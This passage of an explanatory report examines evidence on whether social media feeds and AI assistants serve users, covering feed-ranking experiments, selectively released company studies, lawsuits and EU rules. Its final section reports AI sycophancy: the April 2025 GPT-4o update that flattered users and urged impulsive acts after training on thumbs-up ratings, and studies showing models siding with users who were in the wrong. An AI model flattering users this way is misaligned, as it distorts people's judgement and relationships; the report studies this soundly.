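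The extension also asked people, in their feeds, whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. The 2,297 answers showed no significant effect, but the margin of error was 0.55. The result is compatible with large effects in either direction, whether that margin is in points on the five-point scale or in standard deviations.

The paper's summary gives a period of six months, which is longer than the surveys cover. The new rankings began between 6 September and 21 October, and the last survey closed on 20 January, so nobody had used a new feed for more than about four and a half months when they answered. The three rankings that added posts reached Facebook only eight days before the pre-election survey opened. Since the well-being questions covered two weeks, some of those answers partly reflect use of the old Facebook feed.

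### Drop-out and desktop use

More than 250,000 people began a screening questionnaire, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only about 53% of those who kept it answered a follow-up survey, and 3,739 people completed the final survey.

The early losses don't bias the comparison between feeds. Everyone kept the ordinary ranking for at least the first 14 days, so people who removed the extension in the first week had never seen a new feed. Later losses are a greater concern, but almost the same share of people answered a follow-up survey with and without the new rankings. Stray and colleagues also checked whether the kinds of people who usually answer surveys were equally likely to do so in both groups, and found no difference.

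Drop-out limits who the results apply to. People willing to keep a research extension for months may be more patient than others or care less about their feeds. The sample was also 62% Democratic or Democratic-leaning.

A bigger problem is that the extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants kept their ordinary feeds on their phones. They qualified if they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the extension covered half of each participant's use and its effect is proportional to coverage, the same feed on all their devices would have twice the effect, and the interval for well-being would widen to between −0.08 and +0.07 SD. In that case, the experiment couldn't rule out a benefit as large as that from quitting Facebook.

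Recruiting more people would be expensive. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation during the election season, although the team had budgeted $20. The whole project cost almost $1 million. The team expects that a future experiment could halve the cost per participant.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

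X offers both a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers can compare the two without an extension or the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users to one feed or the other for seven weeks.

The experiment's results depended on which feed people started with. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which uses the experiment to build a model of feeds, reports that switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

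PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that the researchers suspected early exposure to a ranked feed has a lasting effect on behaviour. For example, a user may follow new accounts because the ranked feed showed them to her, and still get their posts after she switches to the chronological feed.

This may be one reason Meta's 2020 experiment found no political effects, since people had used ranked feeds for years before the researchers turned the ranking off. Tests of well-being claims could have the same problem. If a company's new ranking leads people to follow accounts that make them miserable, switching some of them back to the old ranking a year later may do little, and the company could wrongly conclude that the new ranking was harmless. Keeping a holdout group on the old ranking from the start avoids this mistake.

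### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested how hiding toxic content affects engagement. They recruited 742 people and, after a two-week baseline, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. The software treated an item as toxic if it predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic.

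The filter hid about 7% of what people would have seen. In *Essays on Economics of Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) reports that time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, while time on other sites, mainly other social media, rose by 1.8 minutes. The extension didn't change what participants wrote, but their posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

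In a separate survey experiment, toxic posts made people curious. Beknazar-Yuzbashev concludes that toxicity can raise engagement while lowering welfare, though he describes the evidence on welfare as mixed. A company that judged a toxicity filter by time spent would be inclined to reject it.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) complicates that conclusion. This later experiment used a similar filter on Facebook, X and Reddit, and measured anxiety and depression with standard clinical questionnaires. The filter cut toxic items from about 8% of what people saw to almost none. After six weeks, people with the filter had symptoms that were worse by 0.15 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). The share with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points.

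Gaps in conversations alone don't explain the harm, because a comparison group whose extension hid a similar amount of material at random was no worse off than people with untouched feeds. People with the filter were also no more likely than others to report a change in their social media experience. The effect appeared during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in 2025.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first round's six-week survey, so the loneliness result comes from part of the sample.

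The size of the main effect is a reason for caution. The estimated benefit of hiding a small share of posts, only on people's computers, is two and a half times that of quitting Facebook in 2020. The analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and statistically significant estimates from samples of this size tend to be too large. Drop-out didn't differ between the groups, but the people who remained could still be unusual.

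The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's toxicity ranking is the closest thing to a second test. It had almost no effect on well-being, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06 SD. But the ranking moved hostile posts down without removing them, and the study measured general well-being instead of symptoms. The harm may come from losing part of a conversation altogether. A direct test could randomly assign people to feeds that hide toxic posts, demote them or put them behind a warning label, and give everyone the same questionnaires. The 2026 experiment is good evidence that a company can't assume a cleaner feed is better for its users, but one experiment isn't enough to show that such filters are usually harmful.

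### Choosing between the designs

| | Joint experiment with Meta | Browser extension | Switching between X's own feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds researchers can test | Any that the company can build and agrees to | Rearranged, removed or added posts | The ones X offers |
| Devices | Phones and computers | Computers | Phones and computers |
| Independence | The company runs both feeds and holds the data | Researchers run the new feed and keep their own logs | Researchers need no agreement with X |
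| Length of the tests | Three months | Ten days to about four and a half months | Seven weeks |
| Effects on people outside the test | Largely missed | Largely missed | Largely missed |

A joint experiment is the most realistic, because it can change the feed wherever people use it. A browser extension gives researchers more independence. It can't stop the company from changing the ordinary feed during a test, but its logs can help researchers notice if that happens. Bagchi and colleagues had to look for such a change in a separate dataset, which Facebook hasn't updated since 2022.

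Extensions also help with the expectation problem in deactivation studies, since people may not notice that one has moved 15 posts. Meta's objection to Project Mercury would be much weaker against a study that hid its ranking change well.

None of these experiments shows what would happen if everyone got the new feed, because a few thousand scattered volunteers are too few to make politicians or publishers change what they post. Participants' own comments became less toxic, which suggests that a filter could improve other people's feeds too. Stray and colleagues expect a full launch to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, for similar reasons. That is plausible, but the direction of any change in well-being is less clear because the small test found no effect on it.

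Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose feeds like these. It could allow longer tests, though an evaluator would still need to offer or recommend the feeds at random.

Browser extensions can test changes to a feed's display much more easily than changes to its ranking. To test hidden like counts, outside researchers could hide the counts in the browsers of a random half of volunteers and survey all of them. New ranking weights are harder to test because an extension receives only the posts the new ranking selected. It can reorder those posts but can't recover others that the old ranking would have chosen, so only the company can run the old and new feeds side by side.

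## Weighing results that a company chose to release or withhold

A company that tests a new feed against the old one also decides whether to publish the result. Companies tend to publish results that make them look good. Most of the unflattering ones come out through former employees and lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers have as much reason to pick the worst results as companies have to pick the best. Results that helped neither side are missing from both sources, so someone who reads both may wrongly believe the record is complete.

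### How choosing results creates an effect

Suppose a company gives a new feed to 2,000 people, keeps another 2,000 on the old one and asks everyone eight questions. The new feed has no effect on anyone. Chance will still move each difference between the groups, typically by about 0.03 SD (√(2/2,000)), so the results might look like this, with positive numbers favouring the new feed:

| Question | New feed minus old feed |
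|---|---|
| Sleep | +0.05 SD |
| Happiness | +0.02 SD |
| Loneliness | +0.01 SD |
| Connection with friends | +0.01 SD |
| Time well spent | 0.00 SD |
| Life satisfaction | −0.01 SD |
| Anxiety | −0.03 SD |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.05 SD |
| Average | 0.00 SD |

Even if the new feed had no effect, the company could use real numbers to announce that people with the feed slept better, and plaintiffs could cite real numbers from the same spreadsheet as evidence that it made people compare themselves with others more.

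The more questions the company asks, the better its best result will look. These figures assume groups of the same size, no true effect and unrelated questions:

| Questions asked | Average size of the best result | Chance of at least one "significant" improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | +0.04 SD | 12% |
| 10 | +0.05 SD | 22% |
| 20 | +0.06 SD | 40% |

If a company asks ten questions about a feed change that has no effect, the best result is about as large as the real effects of ranking changes usually are. The problem is milder in practice because the answers are correlated, as happy people also tend to be less anxious. A reader can correct for it by requiring stronger evidence. In a test of this size, a single result needs to reach about 0.06 SD to be significant, while the best of eight needs to reach about 0.09 SD. The reader can make this correction only if the company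 discloses how many questions it asked.

Whole studies can go missing in the same way. Imagine that a company runs 100 tests, and that no test appears in both of the last two columns:

| Result for users | Tests run | Published by the company | Revealed in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| No detectable difference | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Worse | 20 | 1 | 14 |

Users were better off in 80% of the published tests and worse off in 78% of those revealed in lawsuits. Combining the two groups doesn't remove the selection bias, because tests that found no difference are less likely to appear in either. Only 6 of the 38 known tests found no difference, which makes changes to the feed seem to matter far more often than they do.

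A company's decision not to publish a test is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. In this example, the company left 80 tests unpublished, and users were worse off in 19 of them (24%), compared with 20% of all the tests. Most of the unpublished results were just unremarkable. Cancelling a study after seeing unwelcome early results, as the school districts say Meta did with Project Mercury, is more suspicious.

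### A catalogue of Meta's own studies

In January 2026, Haidt, Rausch and colleagues at New York University published a website cataloguing 31 internal Meta studies from 2018 to 2024. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* explains that whistleblowers leaked some of the studies and others became public through litigation. The catalogue sorts the studies into seven groups, three of which contain testimony about harm. The others contain correlational studies, studies that followed people over time, experiments, and reviews of academic research by Meta's staff.

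These studies deserve attention because Meta can link what people saw to what they did or felt afterwards, which outside researchers can rarely do. But much of the catalogue consists of descriptions taken from legal briefs, and it is meant to include everything public, not everything Meta found. It also cautions that testimony isn't definitive, since witnesses can be mistaken or lying, and says that the scale of harm "suggests (though does not prove)" that social media drove the decline in teenagers' mental health.

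Nobody outside Meta knows how many studies the 31 were drawn from, so the number that found harm can't show how often Meta's research found it. The summaries can also overstate the documents' findings. After Babel writes that Meta's researchers concluded in Project Mercury that social media harms mental health, but the researcher it quotes claimed a causal effect only on social comparison.

The catalogue openly takes the position that social media is unsafe for children and that governments should raise the minimum age. It argues that well-known reviews reveal much larger associations when the analysis focuses on heavy use, on depression or anxiety, and on adolescent girls. That focus may be right, but each of those three choices makes the association larger, so a new study should fix them in advance. The catalogue is most useful to an evaluator as a list of documents to ask for.

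### Counting posts or asking people

A company can also make a problem look small by choosing what to count. Instagram's 2021 survey, known internally as BEEF (the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework), asked 237,923 users about bad experiences on the app in the previous seven days. According to the complaint US states filed against Meta in 2023, about 28% had witnessed bullying and about 8% had been bullied. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances.

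Around the same time, Meta estimated in its public enforcement report that content breaking its rules on bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram. The states argued that such figures gave the public a false impression of safety. Meta has replied that surveys and counts of rule-breaking content measure different things, and that it uses both.

Meta is right that the two measures differ, and both figures can be true. If each item a user views has a 0.055% chance of being bullying, and she views 600 items a week, her chance of seeing at least one bullying item that week is 1 − 0.99945⁶⁰⁰, or 28%. The 600 is invented, and bullying reaches some people much more than others, but the calculation shows how a tiny share of views can affect a large share of people.

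The survey also picks up harm that the other count omits. A classmate's joke may hurt without breaking any rule, and Meta's estimate left out bullying that the company could recognise only if the target reported it. But people may misremember when something happened, and those who have had a bad week may be more willing to answer. The survey is still the better measure of whether users are better off, because its answers come from the users themselves.

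The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show what Instagram's design contributed. Instagram could easily add one by giving a new protection to a random half of teenagers and asking both halves the same questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 13% to 12% in the share of teenagers reporting unwanted advances, it would need answers from about 17,000 in each group.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

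When TikTok announced its default limit for teenagers in March 2023, it also published a favourable test result. An earlier prompt encouraging teenagers to manage their screen time had raised the use of its screen-time tools by 234% in the first month. This increase is hard to interpret without a starting figure. If 2% of teenagers had used the tools before, a 234% rise would bring the share to 6.7%. The figure also measures how many people used a tool, not whether they spent less time on the app.

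In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on badly redacted passages in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok. According to the complaint, TikTok's tests of its 60-minute daily limit found that teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or 1.4%. If every teenager would otherwise have spent 108.5 minutes, and those who obeyed the limit stopped at 60, about 3% obeyed it.

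That figure is rough, because use varies widely and the reported passages don't make clear whether TikTok compared random groups or only compared use before and after. The reduction was much larger in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, where people who set their own limits, and mostly couldn't override them on the spot, cut their use by 22 minutes a day. Some of the gap is because they were adults who had volunteered for a study, but a limit that a teenager can dismiss with a passcode is also much weaker.

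The complaint says TikTok judged the limit partly by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". By that measure, the limit could succeed through favorable coverage alone, regardless of its effect on teenagers. The complaint also quotes a project manager as writing, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." This remark can be read more charitably, because TikTok had presented the limit as a prompt to make an active decision. If that was the goal, TikTok should have asked teenagers whether they felt more in control, but the reported passages include no such result.

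TikTok told NPR that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". Lawsuits can do this, and TikTok could settle the matter by publishing the full test. The European Commission's own investigation supported the complaint's view of the tools. In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design was addictive and broke EU law, and that its screen-time tools didn't seem to help because they were easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them. Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can answer. The Commission's doubts about the tools also concern how they work, so they add no new estimate of the effect on teenagers.

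### What the American cases decided

In early 2026, American juries found against social media companies twice. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman after finding that Meta and Google had harmed her with addictive products. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. In March, a New Mexico jury penalized Meta $375 million for failing to protect children from online predators.

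Neither verdict measures the effect of changing a feed. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies were responsible for harm to one woman. They could be responsible even if the average effect on all users were zero, since a design that seriously harms a few people may slightly please many others. The New Mexico case was largely about who could reach children rather than the order of posts. The amounts, a $375 million penalty and a $6 million award, don't measure how harmful Instagram's design was either.

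A third trial, brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began in August and might have tested Meta's public statements more directly. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had found in June that there were factual disputes about alleged deception and harmful design, which left them for a jury. The jury never decided them, because Meta settled with most of the country less than ten days into the trial, admitting no wrongdoing. The judge approved the settlement within hours of its filing (Ruwitch, 2026).

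### What Meta agreed to, and who has to measure it

The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion, and most of its terms last for ten years. Meta (2026) lists the new protections for users under 18. An audit could confirm that each one exists, but finding out whether it helps would take other evidence:

| Protection | What an audit can check | What would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent agrees to lift the limit | Whether the limit takes effect, even with a second account | Less unwanted time on all apps combined |
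| No feed from midnight to 6am by default | Whether posts still load | More sleep |
| Like counts hidden by default | Whether any counts remain visible | Less negative comparison, or better mood |
| The option of a feed that isn't personalised | Whether the choice lasts | Greater satisfaction among teenagers who were offered it |

Direct messages are exempt from the time restrictions. The third protection brings back Project Daisy as a default, so nearly all of a teenager's friends of the same age in the participating states should also have hidden counts, a condition the 2019 experiment couldn't test. Evaluating the first protection requires a broad measure because, according to Meta, teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another".

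An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance with the settlement once a year for five years. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, describe an auditor with access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents to evaluate how it carries out the terms. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay told Bansal and Hendrix that the monitoring would ensure the protections were "actually effective". That seems optimistic if "effective" means that teenagers are better off. Neither JURIST's nor Meta's account of the terms mentions a duty to estimate the effect on mood, sleep or well-being.

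Meta promises to evaluate regularly how often teenagers encounter potentially harmful experiences. Arturo Béjar, who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that harm "must be independently measured" in a way that reflects what young people experience. The public may not see much of the auditor's evidence either. JURIST reports that there will be public summaries, while Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the full reports to remain confidential. They could both be right, but whoever writes the summaries could still choose which results to leave out.

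Meta also says the agreement will create an independent research foundation, and that it will share data from consenting users with the foundation. This could be valuable, particularly if the foundation can survey the same teenagers several times. But teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't, and if everyone gets the protections at once, there will be no untreated group for comparison.

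Comparing states offers little help with that. According to Meta's list, every state except Florida and New Mexico has joined. Two states are too few for local events to average out in a difference-in-differences study comparing their teenagers with those in the other states. New Mexico also has its own case against Meta. Teenagers in other countries might work as a comparison group instead, provided Meta doesn't introduce the same protections there.

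Randomising reminders would be better. Meta must periodically remind teenagers that they can choose the non-personalised feed. If the states allowed Meta to send the first reminder to a random half of teenagers some months early, researchers could survey both halves before the other half received theirs. As with a randomised prompt to hide like counts, they could then estimate the effect of the non-personalised feed on teenagers who switched because of the reminder.

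The settlement may also change what companies announce. According to the California Attorney General's Office, a court order now forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. This makes unsupported promises of better well-being riskier. Meta could respond with better evidence or with vaguer promises that nobody can test.

### What European law opens up

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more rights to see what companies know. It places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Each service must assess every year whether its design, including its recommender, creates serious risks to people's physical or mental well-being. It must also pay for an independent annual audit and publish the reports, although it may remove confidential passages. The audit covers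 compliance with the law, so a company can pass it without showing that any change helped its users.

Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, and their project must concern risks the law covers. A national regulator assesses the application. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request, for example to protect trade secrets.

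The Commission's rules give the results of A/B tests as an example of data that researchers might request. This directly addresses selective reporting, because a researcher could ask for all the outcomes of a test when the company has announced only the best one. However, the law doesn't let researchers order a new experiment, and they can hardly request the results of a test they don't know about. Companies must publish an overview of the data they hold, but it might not list individual tests.

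The older legal right to study public posts can be hard for researchers to use. In October 2025 the Commission found, again on a preliminary basis, that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. The United States has no comparable law, and After Babel says Meta lobbies against a bill that would require companies to share data with researchers.

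### What a company would have to disclose

A company doesn't need to wait for a court or a regulator. Its own result would be credible if it released:

- **The plan, dated before the test.** It should name the main outcome, the groups of users the company will examine separately and the day the test will end.
- **Every test of the same change,** including cancelled ones, with the reason for stopping. Without this list, readers can't tell whether they are seeing the only test or the best of six.
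- **The exact version and dates,** along with anything else the company altered in either feed during the test.
- **All the outcomes it measured,** with the wording of the questions and a confidence interval for each result.
- **How many people it assigned, invited and heard from in each group,** and how many left the service.
- **Access for an outside team** that can rerun the analysis and publish without permission, as the academics in the 2020 election study could.

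The company's choices about which outcomes and which studies to release matter most, because outsiders can't check results they don't know about. The outside team should therefore see the company's internal log of experiments, which includes abandoned tests, as well as the data from the test the company wants to publicise.

For TikTok's limit, most of this would fit on a page. It would list how many teenagers did and did not have the limit, what share entered the passcode, and how the two groups differed in daily use, sleep and sense of control. It would also show the fall of 1.5 minutes alongside the 234% rise in the use of screen-time tools.

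## What has been measured about AI assistants and their users' interests

Companies that offer AI assistants make promises much like those about feeds. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It said it cared more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls protecting its users' well-being a core priority.

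OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, to learn whether ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a form of engagement, and Instagram's engineers rely on them too. Such visits are weak evidence that an assistant serves people's considered interests, since people may return because it gives good advice or because it flatters them.

The evidence on these promises covers how much users like the replies, how the assistant behaves, how its advice affects users' judgement and relationships, and how users feel days or weeks later. The companies' announcements rely mainly on the first two, which are the easiest to measure but the furthest from what the companies promised.

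### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The company wanted the assistant's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, but the update made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

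The cause lay partly in how OpenAI trains its models. A model writes replies to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The weight on each signal affects what the model learns, much as ranking weights affect what a feed shows. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. That signal and other changes, such as better use of memory, had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

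An invented example shows how a small shift can tip the balance. A user describes a risky business plan, and the model can either point out its weaknesses or praise it:

| Reply | Main signal | Expected user rating | Total, weighted 70/30 | Total, weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the weaknesses | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

With 70% of the weight on the main signal, training favours the frank reply. With 60%, it favours the flattering one.

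Before launch, the update got generally good results on OpenAI's standard test sets, which cover personality as well as skills such as maths and coding. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. It also had no pre-launch test that measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

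The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give expert testers more weight, to consider trials with volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

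### Why users' approval was a poor guide

OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained this update partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved, so the A/B test was much weaker evidence than it looked.

People also rate a reply before they know its consequences. If the assistant encourages a user to confront her boss, she may press thumbs-up immediately but find out only days later whether the advice was good. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

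Measuring satisfaction for longer would correct some mistakes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford of assistants that tried to befriend users. In the first session, people found these assistants 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than cold and formal ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. A company that tested for one day would have greatly overestimated how much people would enjoy the friendlier assistant a month later.

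But the appeal of sycophancy may last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people discussed personal problems with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant for three weeks. Throughout that time, people with the sycophantic assistant found it more helpful and felt more understood than people with the neutral one. They also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. A company that tracked only satisfaction with the assistant would have picked the sycophantic version both on the first day and after three weeks.

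In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the experiment tested first impressions, but it is close to the side-by-side comparisons that companies use.

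The same problem appears in the potato-chip model of engagement, in which a host assumes that guests want whatever they eat. A thumbs-up at least records an opinion, but users give it when a flattering answer feels best.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI later published much more detailed figures on a narrower subject. On 3 October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model, by then GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The results appeared that month in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

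| | Psychosis or mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users whose conversations show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in an automated test, old GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies in the same test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

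To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each area. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. OpenAI then trained the model to follow the guides and measured how often it did. The automated tests used more than 1,000 conversations in each area, chosen because they were likely to draw bad replies, so the failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use.

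The share of users affected is small, but 0.15% of the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users OpenAI had reported that spring would be 750,000 people. The true number could be well above or below that because, as OpenAI warns, even an accurate detector may produce more false alarms than real cases when something is this rare.

Like TikTok's 234% rise in the use of its screen-time tools, the falls in real use are hard to interpret without a starting rate.

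The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing part because people with relevant training judged the replies, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings show a smaller improvement than the automated test, in which unacceptable replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. But the clinicians compared the new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the automated test's baseline was the August version of GPT-5, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated scoring was too generous. Having clinicians rate both versions of GPT-5 on the same conversations would show whether it was.

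An outside comparison of the two models was less favorable to GPT-5. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants, in which experts compared AI advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI advice higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth, but GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. These were everyday requests for advice rather than emergencies, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures. It suggests that a company can make a model less sycophantic and experts can still like its advice less.

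All of OpenAI's percentages are based on the model's replies. A reply that gives a suicidal user a crisis line's number meets the standard whether or not the user calls. The figures are good evidence that the model now follows OpenAI's guides more often, but they don't measure how many people were better off as a result.

User preference also doesn't show whether a change helps in such rare cases. In 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, its testers had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This result is reassuring about side effects, but those chats didn't involve the risks the summaries are meant to detect.

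### How often assistants tell people what they want to hear

Outside researchers can measure sycophancy without a company's permission by sending a model questions and scoring its answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models this way, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

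Reddit's verdicts reflect the values of its users, but the results held up when the researchers used other people's judgements instead. The models also endorsed the user's behaviour in 47% of cases involving acts such as deceit or forging a signature.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million real conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, the user asked for guidance on their own life. Anthropic then used a classifier to assess whether Claude had been willing to push back, hold its position under pressure, praise ideas only as much as they deserved and speak frankly.

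It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The 9% is compatible with the 51% from Reddit because Cheng and colleagues chose cases where agreeing with the user was incorrect. Most people who ask for guidance haven't done anything wrong, so agreeing with them is often correct.

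Anthropic then trained newer models on examples of relationship guidance and stress-tested them by having them write the next reply in real conversations where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. This is useful evidence that training can reduce sycophancy. But if many of the conversations had come from Opus 4.6, the test would favour Opus 4.7, because Anthropic would have selected conversations in which the older model had done badly.

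### What flattery does to users' judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments to find out whether sycophantic advice changes people's minds. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. The table gives the difference that sycophancy made, on scales from 1 to 7:

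| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

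All of these differences are statistically significant. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

The last row of the table is relevant to OpenAI's use of return visits. People were more willing to return to the assistant that had left them less ready to make peace, so a company that treats return visits as proof of usefulness would mistake the effect of sycophancy for usefulness.

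The size of the effect depends on the comparison, as it does with feeds. The other assistant in these experiments expressed disapproval of what the user had done, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery making them overconfident. Cheng and colleagues say they didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so participants who became more convinced they were right may have been right.

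Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral assistant by having GPT-4o write a reply with no instructions about whose side to take, then using the model again to remove any affirming language. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person more, or see the other side less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but this result strengthens the suspicion that criticism produced part of the effect they found.

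The three-week experiment randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about problems such as whether to end a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic assistant:

- rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 SD);
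- showed a weaker preference for close friends and family over the assistant as a source of personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale;
- spent about as much time with other people;
- did not differ detectably in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them.

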